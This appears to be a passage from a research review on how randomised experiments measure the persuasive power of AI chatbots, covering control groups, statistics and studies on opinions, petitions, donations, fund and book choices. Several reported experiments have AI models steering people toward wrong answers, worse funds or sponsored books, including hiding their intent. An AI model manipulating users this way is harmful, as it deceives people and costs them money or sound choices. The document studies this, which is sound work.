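Regression to the mean also affects models, prompts and persuaders that researchers select because of their results. Bland gives the example of magazine cover stars, whose next film often flops. Celebrities get on the cover after unusual success, which is partly due to luck. For the same reason, the model at the top of a persuasion ranking will probably do worse if someone tests it again.

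Suppose a bank tries 20 prompts for its chatbot, each in a separate trial. The average effect is 5 percentage points and the best prompt scores 10. A shrinkage estimate pulls each result towards the average, according to how much of the variation between results is real:

shrunken estimate = average + B × (measured effect − average)

B = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of chance errors)

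If the true effects and the chance errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, B is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and the best prompt's estimated effect falls from 10 to 7.5 points. With four times as many participants, the standard deviation of the errors would halve, B would be 0.8, and the estimate would be 9 points. The bank can estimate the variance of the true effects, which it can't observe directly, by subtracting the error variance from the variance of its 20 results.

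Shrinkage can also change the ranking. A prompt that scored 11 points in a much smaller trial, where the errors had a standard deviation of 4, would have a B of 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. Its estimate would be 6.2 points, below that of the prompt that scored 10.

The first experiment by Costello and colleagues, with 1,290 participants, shows why shrinking estimates toward the average is worthwhile. In the seven versions where the AI was free to use evidence, belief fell by between 9.1 and 13.8 points. The largest fall came when the AI was instructed to keep its replies short, but this is not good evidence that short replies work best, because the confidence intervals imply that chance alone would produce at least as much variation among the seven results. The estimated variance of the true effects is therefore zero, and the shrunken estimate for short replies is the average of all seven, between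 11 and 12 points.

Even if each of the bank's 20 prompts had a perfect control group, the top score would still be partly luck. The most reliable check is to test the top-scoring prompt again on new participants.

### Guessing what the researchers want

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers that arises because they guess what the researchers expect. A woman who has just heard a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory she believes can easily guess what the researchers hope she'll say. Comparing her group with a control group that discussed cats doesn't remove the effect, because the control participants can't make that guess.

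To measure demand effects, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. These participants were more likely to identify the hypothesis, but the experiments' results didn't change. Some workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could comply when they had a reason to, since a 25-cent bonus for supporting the hypothesis raised one effect by 14 percentage points in that group, but bonuses had no detectable influence on participants from another survey company. On the most pessimistic reading of their data, they estimate that demand adds two or three percentage points to an ordinary result.

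Later online experiments had similar results. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some participants that they expected generous gifts to a stranger. The share who thought this was the hypothesis rose from 14% to 57%, but the average gift was 35 cents out of a dollar, not significantly different from the 32 cents given by people who had heard nothing. Across this and two other experiments, one on a moral dilemma and one on attitudes to groups, the team estimates that typical demand effects are below 0.2 standard deviations. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations over 11 tasks. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, considered a dishonest researcher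 who pushes participants hard in whichever direction suits him, and found no evidence that this could cancel or reverse the effects they studied. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the likely impact is limited.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* provides the least reassuring evidence. It combined 252 estimates from 52 studies. The average effect was again small, at 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. According to Woodley and colleagues, most of those studies tested students in person, and the effects were smaller online.

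In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a typical demand effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 3 points on the belief scale, too small to explain the 13-point difference between the groups. It could fully explain a 2-point effect, though, and many persuasion effects are that small. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points among these participants, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, a difference well within the margin of error. However, this test could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, and the warning may have made some people more compliant and others more stubborn. An effect that persists for weeks is further evidence against a demand effect, since participants have less reason to keep up a polite answer by then.

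### Being asked twice, and running out of scale

Answering the first question can change a person's answer to the second. Someone who has to explain why she believes a theory may notice gaps in her reasoning before the AI replies. Costello and colleagues normally asked participants to rate their belief only after they had described their evidence. When the researchers asked for the rating first, belief fell by about the same amount, 10.3 points. A control group accounts for this kind of change if its members answer the same questions.

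A control group can't correct for people who stick to their first answer in order to seem consistent. Mummolo and Peterson mention earlier researchers who worried about this and asked their key question only in the final survey. If Ana privately likes plan A less after talking to the chatbot but repeats her rating of 80, part of the chatbot's real effect is missing from the data. Researchers can check for this by asking a random part of each group for their rating only after the conversation. Randomisation already makes the groups comparable on average, so the first answer improves precision but isn't essential.

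The ends of the scale cause a similar difficulty. A saver who rates plan A at 95 can go up by only 5 points but down by 95, so chance changes will tend to lower her score. A control group shows the same drift, so subtracting its change corrects for this. But if a chatbot makes a saver who is already at 100 even more certain, no comparison with a control group will detect it. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the average belief before the conversation was 81.8. An AI that argued for these theories would have had about 18 points of room on average, compared with 82 for one that argued against them, and could have looked much less persuasive even if it was equally persuasive.

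## Randomised conversations that measure opinions

Most of the strong evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different conversations and ask for their opinion before and after. Random assignment removes the bias that regression to the mean causes in simple before-and-after measurements, but researchers still have to choose what the control group does. The same AI can appear to shift opinion by 10 percentage points or not at all, depending on that choice.

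### The standard design

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to a conversation with a model that argued for the position or to a control condition with no persuasive conversation. There were 707 positions, and the models used one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again. Compared with the control group, the average version of the AI moved opinion 9.4 percentage points towards its side.

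Researchers usually compare the groups' second ratings while adjusting for the first. People's opinions differ from one another far more than a short chat changes them, and the adjustment makes the estimate more precise by reducing the noise from those differences.

1. The average of a group of N/2 people has a variance of s² / (N/2), which is 2s²/N.
2. The variance of the difference between two such averages is the sum of their variances, 4s²/N, so its standard error is 2s/√N.
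3. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of r within each group, the first rating accounts for a share r² of the variance in the second. Only 1 − r² remains as noise.
4. The adjusted standard error is therefore

2s√(1 − r²) / √N

Adjusting for people's first ratings can decide whether a study detects an effect. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves between Kamala Harris (0) and Donald Trump (100) before and after talking with an AI that supported one of the two. Their model accounted for 94% of the variation in the second ratings, nearly all of it through the first ratings. The estimated effect was 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). By the formula above, the same estimate without adjustment would have had an interval of roughly −0.6 to 6.4, which includes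 zero. The team would then have needed about 16 times as many people to match the published precision.

Subtracting the first rating from the second is usually less precise than adjusting for the first rating. If both ratings have standard deviation s and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r)s², while adjustment leaves (1 − r)(1 + r)s², which is never larger. When r is below 0.5, subtraction is even less precise than ignoring the first rating.

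Adjusting for participants' first rating works because they give it before being assigned to a group. Adjusting for something that happens later, such as how much people enjoyed the chat, could remove part of the effect.

Experiments with human persuaders need further precautions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations. Eighteen conversations with one debater are weaker evidence about debaters in general than one conversation each with 18 debaters, so the analysis allows for differences between persuaders, as well as for persuadees who took part more than once. Between 4% and 5% of persuadees in the paper's opinion experiments left before giving a second rating, and in two of the three experiments the dropout rate differed between groups. This could make the groups less comparable despite randomisation, but the AI was still more persuasive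 than the humans even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left.

### Converting between units

Two studies can report the same effect in ways that sound very different. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the AI group support a policy at the end of an experiment, one study could report an increase of 10 percentage points and another a relative increase of 25%.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
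|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50 − 40 | +10 pp |
| Relative increase | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| Odds ratio | (50/50) / (40/60) | 1.5 |
| Persuasion rate | 10 / 60 | about 17% |

The odds are the number of supporters divided by the number of non-supporters. The persuasion rate is the gain in support divided by the 60% of people who wouldn't have supported the policy anyway. It equals the share of those people whom the AI won over, but only if the AI turned nobody against the policy.

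A point on a 0 to 100 scale is also different from a percentage point in the share of supporters. If everybody moves from 60 to 70, the average rating rises by 10 points but nobody changes sides. The average also rises by 10 points if a fifth of people move from 25 to 75 and the rest don't move, but then support rises by 20 percentage points. Researchers who combine studies with different scales often divide each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a 10-point effect becomes 0.33 standard deviations.

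### What each comparison group can answer

| Comparison group | What the comparison with the AI group estimates |
|---|---|
| No contact | The effect of the whole encounter with the AI |
| Unrelated AI chat | The effect of discussing this subject, beyond that of using a chatbot |
| One-sided static text | What a conversation adds to reading an argument |
| Campaign advertisement | What a campaign gains per person if people chat instead of watching its advertisement |
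| Human persuader | What changes if an AI takes over a person's conversations |
| AI with the opposite aim | How far the choice of aim can move opinion |
| Deliberative poll | Whether the AI moves opinion in the same direction as a balanced discussion |

A bank deciding whether to install a chatbot needs a no-contact group to measure the total change in its customers' choices. That total includes the effect of spending ten minutes thinking about savings, which a leaflet or a quiz might also have produced. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) included a partial no-contact group by accident. Its control participants were meant to watch a video unrelated to politics. A technical fault then replaced another group's campaign video with a blank page, and the researchers moved those people into the control group.

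An active control separates the effect of discussing the subject from the effect of using a chatbot. If people who discuss AI regulation with a friendly chatbot become 8 points more favourable to AI, and people who discuss holidays with it become 3 points more favourable, then discussing regulation accounts for only 5 of the 8 points. Half of the 12 topics in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) concerned chatbots, so the researchers asked their control group to chat about travel. A chat about travel is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a topic such as the minimum wage, so the choice between no contact and an active control should matter less for such topics.

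### Static text and advertisements

An AI can also persuade people without talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written. Reading GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp compared with the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved it by a further 2.9 pp. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 pp and the conversation added 3.6 pp. A short text therefore produced about two thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. (The study describes GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.9 on a base of 6.1 is 48%.)

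Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Hackenburg experiments were unusually large and showed a clear gain with both models, so they are better evidence that conversation helps. But they don't show that the back-and-forth is the reason, because a nine-minute conversation can also fit many more arguments than a 200-word message. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the conversation with a static text of the same length and with as many claims.

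For a political campaign, the alternative to a chatbot is often an advertisement. Chen and colleagues recruited 19,145 people for two experiments. In the first, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the reduced fees that public colleges charge local residents. Others discussed it with one of four chatbots, usually for about seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote about 600 words. The researchers converted answers on a five-point agreement scale into the share of people who supported the policy. Compared with the control group, the video raised support by 13.5 pp and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 pp, a large effect but only 6.8 pp more than the video's.

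The second topic was a $15 minimum wage. The chatbots argued against it and raised opposition by 13.6 pp. Because of the blank page, this topic had no advertisement group, so the team used a figure from an earlier study, in which a similar video had an effect of 9.7 pp. Reweighting that study's participants to resemble the new ones lowered the estimate to 5.9 pp. The chatbots' effect was therefore larger by 3.9 pp without the reweighting and by 7.7 pp with it, but neither comparison is between groups randomised in the same experiment.

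The earlier study, which also included the experiment offering people a dollar to chat, found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements. It used older Claude models, so better models may explain the change in results. Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It had no advertisement group, so its results can be used to rank those models but not to show directly that they outperform an advertisement.

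### Human persuaders

A comparison between an AI and humans depends heavily on which humans take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested several groups on ten UK policy issues. The laypeople were ordinary online survey workers. A tournament among 1,154 such workers selected the most persuasive for a second group. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

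The active control was a chat with an AI on a non-political subject. Against that baseline, the AI persuaders moved opinion by 12.9 pp.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the unrelated chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

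The AI's effect was nearly three times the laypeople's, but only about one and a half times the debaters'. Its 4.6 pp lead over the debaters is based on AI conversations pooled from three experiments, some of which took place months after the debaters' own. The lead is 6.0 pp with only the AI conversations from the debaters' experiment. This second figure is the fairer comparison, because random assignment decided whether those persuadees talked to a debater or an AI.

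The team then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. These debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching increased their effect by an estimated 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 pp.

The AI no longer had a measurable advantage over the coached debaters when, in one arm of the experiment, the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters' effect was 9.7 pp compared with the unrelated chat, so the slowed AI's must have been about the same.

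The slowed AI is the more useful comparison for testing whether AI is better at choosing and wording arguments, but the full-speed AI is more useful to a campaign thinking of replacing its staff, because no campaign would make its chatbot wait a minute and a half. The slowed arm changed both speed and length, so it can't show which mattered more. The slowed AI still wrote more in total than the coached debaters, about 350 words to their 280, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns to their 4.7. The full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words.

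The human persuaders who served as the baseline were also at a disadvantage. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser outside the experiment could paste in prepared answers. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, and a friend or family doctor might have done better than any of them.

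### Deliberative polls

The comparison groups described so far show how much an AI changes opinion, but a large change may be welcome if people have learned something. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compared the changes with those in deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers record opinions before and after a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. Assuming that the resulting changes come mainly from information and reflection, an AI that moves people in the same direction is less worrying than one that moves them the opposite way.

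The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax, energy and voting rules. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned three quarters of them to discuss a topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Across proposals, the average change after an AI conversation was positively associated with the average change in the polls, for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). The group that chatted about travel showed no such association, so discussing the topic, not just using a chatbot, seems responsible.

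On the political questions, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale, but the AI conversations left it practically unchanged. The researchers suggest that chatbots may agree with their users more readily than political opponents do, though they didn't test this.

The deliberative polls took place years earlier with other participants, and nobody randomly assigned people to a poll or a chatbot, so the polls are not a control group in the usual sense. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add in their plain-language account, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that an AI could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance with faulty arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness. The result is therefore evidence about the direction of AI influence,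 but it doesn't show how many opinions improved.

### Comparing one AI with another

In the three elections they studied, Lin and colleagues assigned half the participants to talk with an AI that supported one leading candidate and half to talk with an AI that supported the other, without a control group. The difference between the two groups is the effect of the AI's aim. It was 2.9 points in the United States, as reported above, but 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, when the AI was free to use facts. American voters' first ratings predicted their second ratings unusually well, which suggests that their views of the two candidates were already very firm.

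These figures add together movement in both directions. In Canada, opinions moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after conversations with an AI that supported him, and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after conversations with one that supported Poilievre. The Canadian figure of 10 points therefore isn't comparable with the 12.9 pp measured against an unrelated chat. A fairer figure would be about 5, although there was no control group to show how much opinions would have moved anyway.

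A further experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, shows how easily comparing effects with different baselines can mislead. Among people with moderate views, support was 22.7 points higher after a conversation with an AI in favour than after one with an AI against. Among strong opponents, an AI in favour raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group. The larger figure combines the effects of two AIs, so it doesn't show that moderates were easier to persuade. If each AI was responsible for half of the moderates' gap, each moved them by only about 11 points.

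Comparing versions of an AI can also show what makes it persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points (pp), and the August 2024 version by 8.6 pp. The two were about the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. The researchers predicted from the trend across models that using a hundred times more computing power in that initial training would add about 3.2 pp. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 pp.

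Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 pp in the same experiments. Chen and colleagues tried the same instruction with newer models and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, it raised the estimated effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 pp, but reduced that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. When Lin and colleagues instead forbade the AI to use facts, the gap between the candidates fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. These results are compatible, since a persuader may need some facts without benefiting from more. They also mean that the best strategy for one model may not be the best for the next.

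In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of checkable claims per conversation closely predicted how persuasive each of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders was. The full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. The researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims by itself, so this supports their explanation that more claims increase persuasion, but does not prove it.

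Making more claims did not make the models more accurate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Telling a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

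### Where earlier models stood

The AI's lead over human persuaders is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared human persuaders with models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive. The models led by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the top of that interval is a lead of 2.7 points.

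The average covers very different comparisons. Seven of its 12 estimates came from single messages and five from conversations, and two of the 12 relied on people's ratings of how effective a message seemed. The human comparisons ranged from campaign material to online debate partners. Chance doesn't explain about three quarters of the variation between the estimates, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that AI and humans were equal in every setting. Hölbling and colleagues had too few studies to show reliably which differences mattered. Their result is best read as a record of how models compared with humans in early 2025, and it is little guide to newer models.

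### Paid participants and stated opinions

Participants in all the new experiments described here had agreed to take part in a study, and researchers typically paid them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but most conversations went on for longer, so they seem to have taken some interest. Voters who never chose to discuss politics with a chatbot may pay less attention or react differently. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics for that reason.

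Nearly all these comparisons measure opinions that participants don't have to act on. The Canadian participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share naming Poilievre was 9.8 percentage points higher after a conversation with the AI supporting him than after one with the AI supporting Carney, almost the same as the gap in preferences. But a stated vote is still a survey answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research which found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at moving people to political action. The team therefore also tested the AI and the canvassers on real donations.

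## Randomised experiments that measure choices and actions

A conversation with an AI can change people's actions as well as their stated opinions, but its effect on opinions poorly predicts its effect on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatting with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures.

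### Signing a petition

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it. About four in five then talked for around seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign and had been instructed not to reveal that aim. The others, an active control group, chatted with an AI about a subject such as recycling or antibiotics. Everyone then repeated both ratings and could sign the petition.

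To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Because the request came during a paid study, some participants may have signed to please the researchers (a demand effect). This is a less likely explanation for a signature than for a survey rating, because signing also meant joining a campaign's mailing list.

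In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, whose standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so a 19.7 percentage point rise in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations. On this scale, the effect on action was more than twice the effect on opinion.

A chat with an AI can change people's actions more than their opinions, because people often agree with a cause but haven't done anything about it. Suppose Ben already rates a petition's cause 6 out of 7 but has never seen the petition. He signs after a chat that ends with a request to do so, and his rating stays at 6. Carla's rating rises from 2 to 4 during her chat, but she doesn't sign. An opinion survey would show an effect only on Carla, although the campaign gained only Ben's signature. In an exploratory analysis of the petition data, the effect on signing was concentrated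 among people who already supported the petition, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Whether opinion effects predict action effects

The first experiment combined five models with three types of instruction, giving 15 conditions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but the true correlations may not be zero. An approximate confidence interval for a correlation r across n conditions can be calculated in three steps.

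1. Convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], because the errors in z roughly follow a bell curve.
2. Calculate the standard error of z, which is 1/√(n − 3). This is 0.29 for 15 conditions and 0.45 for eight.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of z, and convert both ends back into correlations.

| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
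| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The intervals are wide despite the thousands of participants because their width depends mainly on the number of conditions. Adding participants only makes the two effects estimated for each condition more precise. The first experiment had about 430 people per condition, so each signing rate still had a standard error of around 2 pp, and such errors pull an observed correlation towards zero. The strategies may also have been too similar to show a relationship, since the best and worst in the second experiment differed by only 7.5 pp on signing. A moderate positive correlation is therefore still possible, though a very strong one is unlikely.

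Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. In the first experiment, conditions in which people said they had learned more also had larger effects on support (r = 0.87), but not on signing (r = −0.15). The intervals for these correlations, calculated by the same method, are 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, so they don't overlap. The second experiment gave almost identical correlations.

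The researchers also compared strategies. In the second experiment, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 pp. The other seven raised signing by about 20 pp on average, a difference of 4 pp with a margin of error of roughly 3 pp. Helping people plan when and where they would act raised signing by 21.2 pp, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 pp. In the first experiment, however, facts did about as well as other instructions (12 pp and 13 pp), so facts may be about as effective for signing as other strategies, rather than worse.

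A developer that ranks ten versions of a chatbot by their effect on opinion could easily misjudge which would collect the most signatures, and so worry about the wrong one. Opinion studies still have some value as a warning, because on average the persuasive chats in the petition experiment raised both support and signing.

### Giving money away

In the donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve. This approach had worked for actions in the petition research, and they used it instead of the general fact-giving that works for opinions. The experiment compared Claude with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. All 2,888 participants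 could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| Comparison | Difference in the share of the bonus donated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against control | +21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against control | +6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7 pp | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One percentage point of a £1 bonus is a penny, so the AI raised an average of 21p more per person than the control chat. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pp. The control group had only 341 people, and an error in its average shifts both effects by the same amount, which changes their ratio but not their difference. With the same 14.7 pp lead, the AI would have been 2.3 times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect was 11.6 pp, and nearly 11 times as effective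 if it was 1.5 pp.

The share of people who gave something was also 6.0 pp higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9 pp more of their bonus on average. The 6.0 pp figure compares everyone in two randomly assigned groups, but the 12.9 pp figure compares only donors. Because the conversation influenced who donated, the two sets of donors may have differed in generosity from the start, so 12.9 pp is not a reliable estimate of how much the AI raised a typical donor's gift.

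### Choosing between a better and a worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which always paid less than the other. Economists call the worse fund a dominated option. Choosing it can be identified as a mistake, which isn't possible for a decision such as giving 40p to charity.

Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Both funds tracked the same fictitious index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. If someone invests x units per period, and G is the total growth factor that the index produces over the six periods, the funds pay

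fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

G is the same for both funds, so it has no bearing on which of them pays more.

| Invested per period | Fund A pays | Fund B pays | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 × G = 43.7G | 44 × 0.97 × G = 42.7G | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 × G = 89.2G | 94 × 0.97 × G = 91.2G | B |

Fund A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units and fund B for anyone who invests 67 or more. Cautious and bold investors who invest the same amount should choose the same fund, because the better fund leaves them with more money whether the index rises or falls. Participants fixed the amount they would invest before they saw the exact fees or received any advice, so the advice couldn't change which fund was better for them.

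The adviser promoted a randomly chosen fund. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
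| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without an adviser, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by about 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. An ordinary steering experiment would have shown only the 52.8-point difference between the two versions. Because one fund is objectively worse, Greubel and colleagues can also determine how much of that difference helped people and how much cost them money.

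The share of people who would have chosen well anyway limits how much good or harm is possible. The persuasion rate accounts for this by dividing each effect by the share of people it could have moved. It was about 65% for the helpful chatbot (23.6 / 36.3) and 46% for the harmful one (29.3 / 63.7). By this measure the chatbot was better at helping than at harming, although the harmful effect was larger in percentage points.

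The comparison with no advice is less secure than the comparison between the two aims. The researchers randomised which fund the chatbot promoted, but they ran the no-advice, chatbot and human-adviser treatments one after another on different days, and the groups differed in some characteristics. Adjusting for these differences changed the two effects only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 pp. The comparison with professional advisers is also weak, since only 200 investors talked to one. With both chatbot presentations pooled, the chatbot's advantage over the professionals was 6.4 pp when promoting the better fund (significant only at the 10% level) and 3.6 pp when promoting the worse one (not significant).

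In the bank version, investors knew that another participant, who represented the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. Knowing this had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the chatbot. But they didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice quiz questions. One group answered alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People answering alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1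 points when arguing for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points.

These are presence effects because they are measured against a solo group, which had no help. A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 had its own solo group, so its effects of +8.3 and −17.5 pp are equally sound. But it had no human persuaders, so its comparison with humans uses those from the first experiment.

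### Choosing a book

Most purchases have no objectively right answer, but researchers can still measure persuasion by comparing people's choices with chance. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, described earlier, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored title when a chatbot tried to persuade them, far more than with a search page or a neutral chatbot. The computer chose the sponsored titles at random, so they were as good as the others on average, and the 20% expected by chance works as a baseline without a separate control group. If publishers had bought the sponsored places, popular books might have filled them, and readers might have chosen those books more than 20% of the time without any persuasion.

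In a second experiment, readers saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and 55.5% still chose a promoted book. This was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, its interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so a label could have a modest protective effect that this experiment was too small to detect. When the researchers instead told the model to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7%. The hidden persuasion was harder to notice, with 14.6% of readers reporting any bias, compared with 22.3% when the model persuaded openly.

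Asking readers whether they noticed bias can't replace a control group. In the open version, the promotion moved about 41% of all readers to a sponsored book (61.2% − 20%), but only 22.3% noticed any steering.

To test whether the promotion had made readers worse off, the researchers let them swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded readers really wanted their books. After learning which titles were sponsored, readers who had talked with a persuading chatbot became about 5 percentage points less likely to keep theirs, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly one in seven of the persuaded readers who had kept a book changed their mind. This test is less exact than one that uses a dominated fund, because it can show that some people regretted their choice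 but not that the others got the book they would have enjoyed most.

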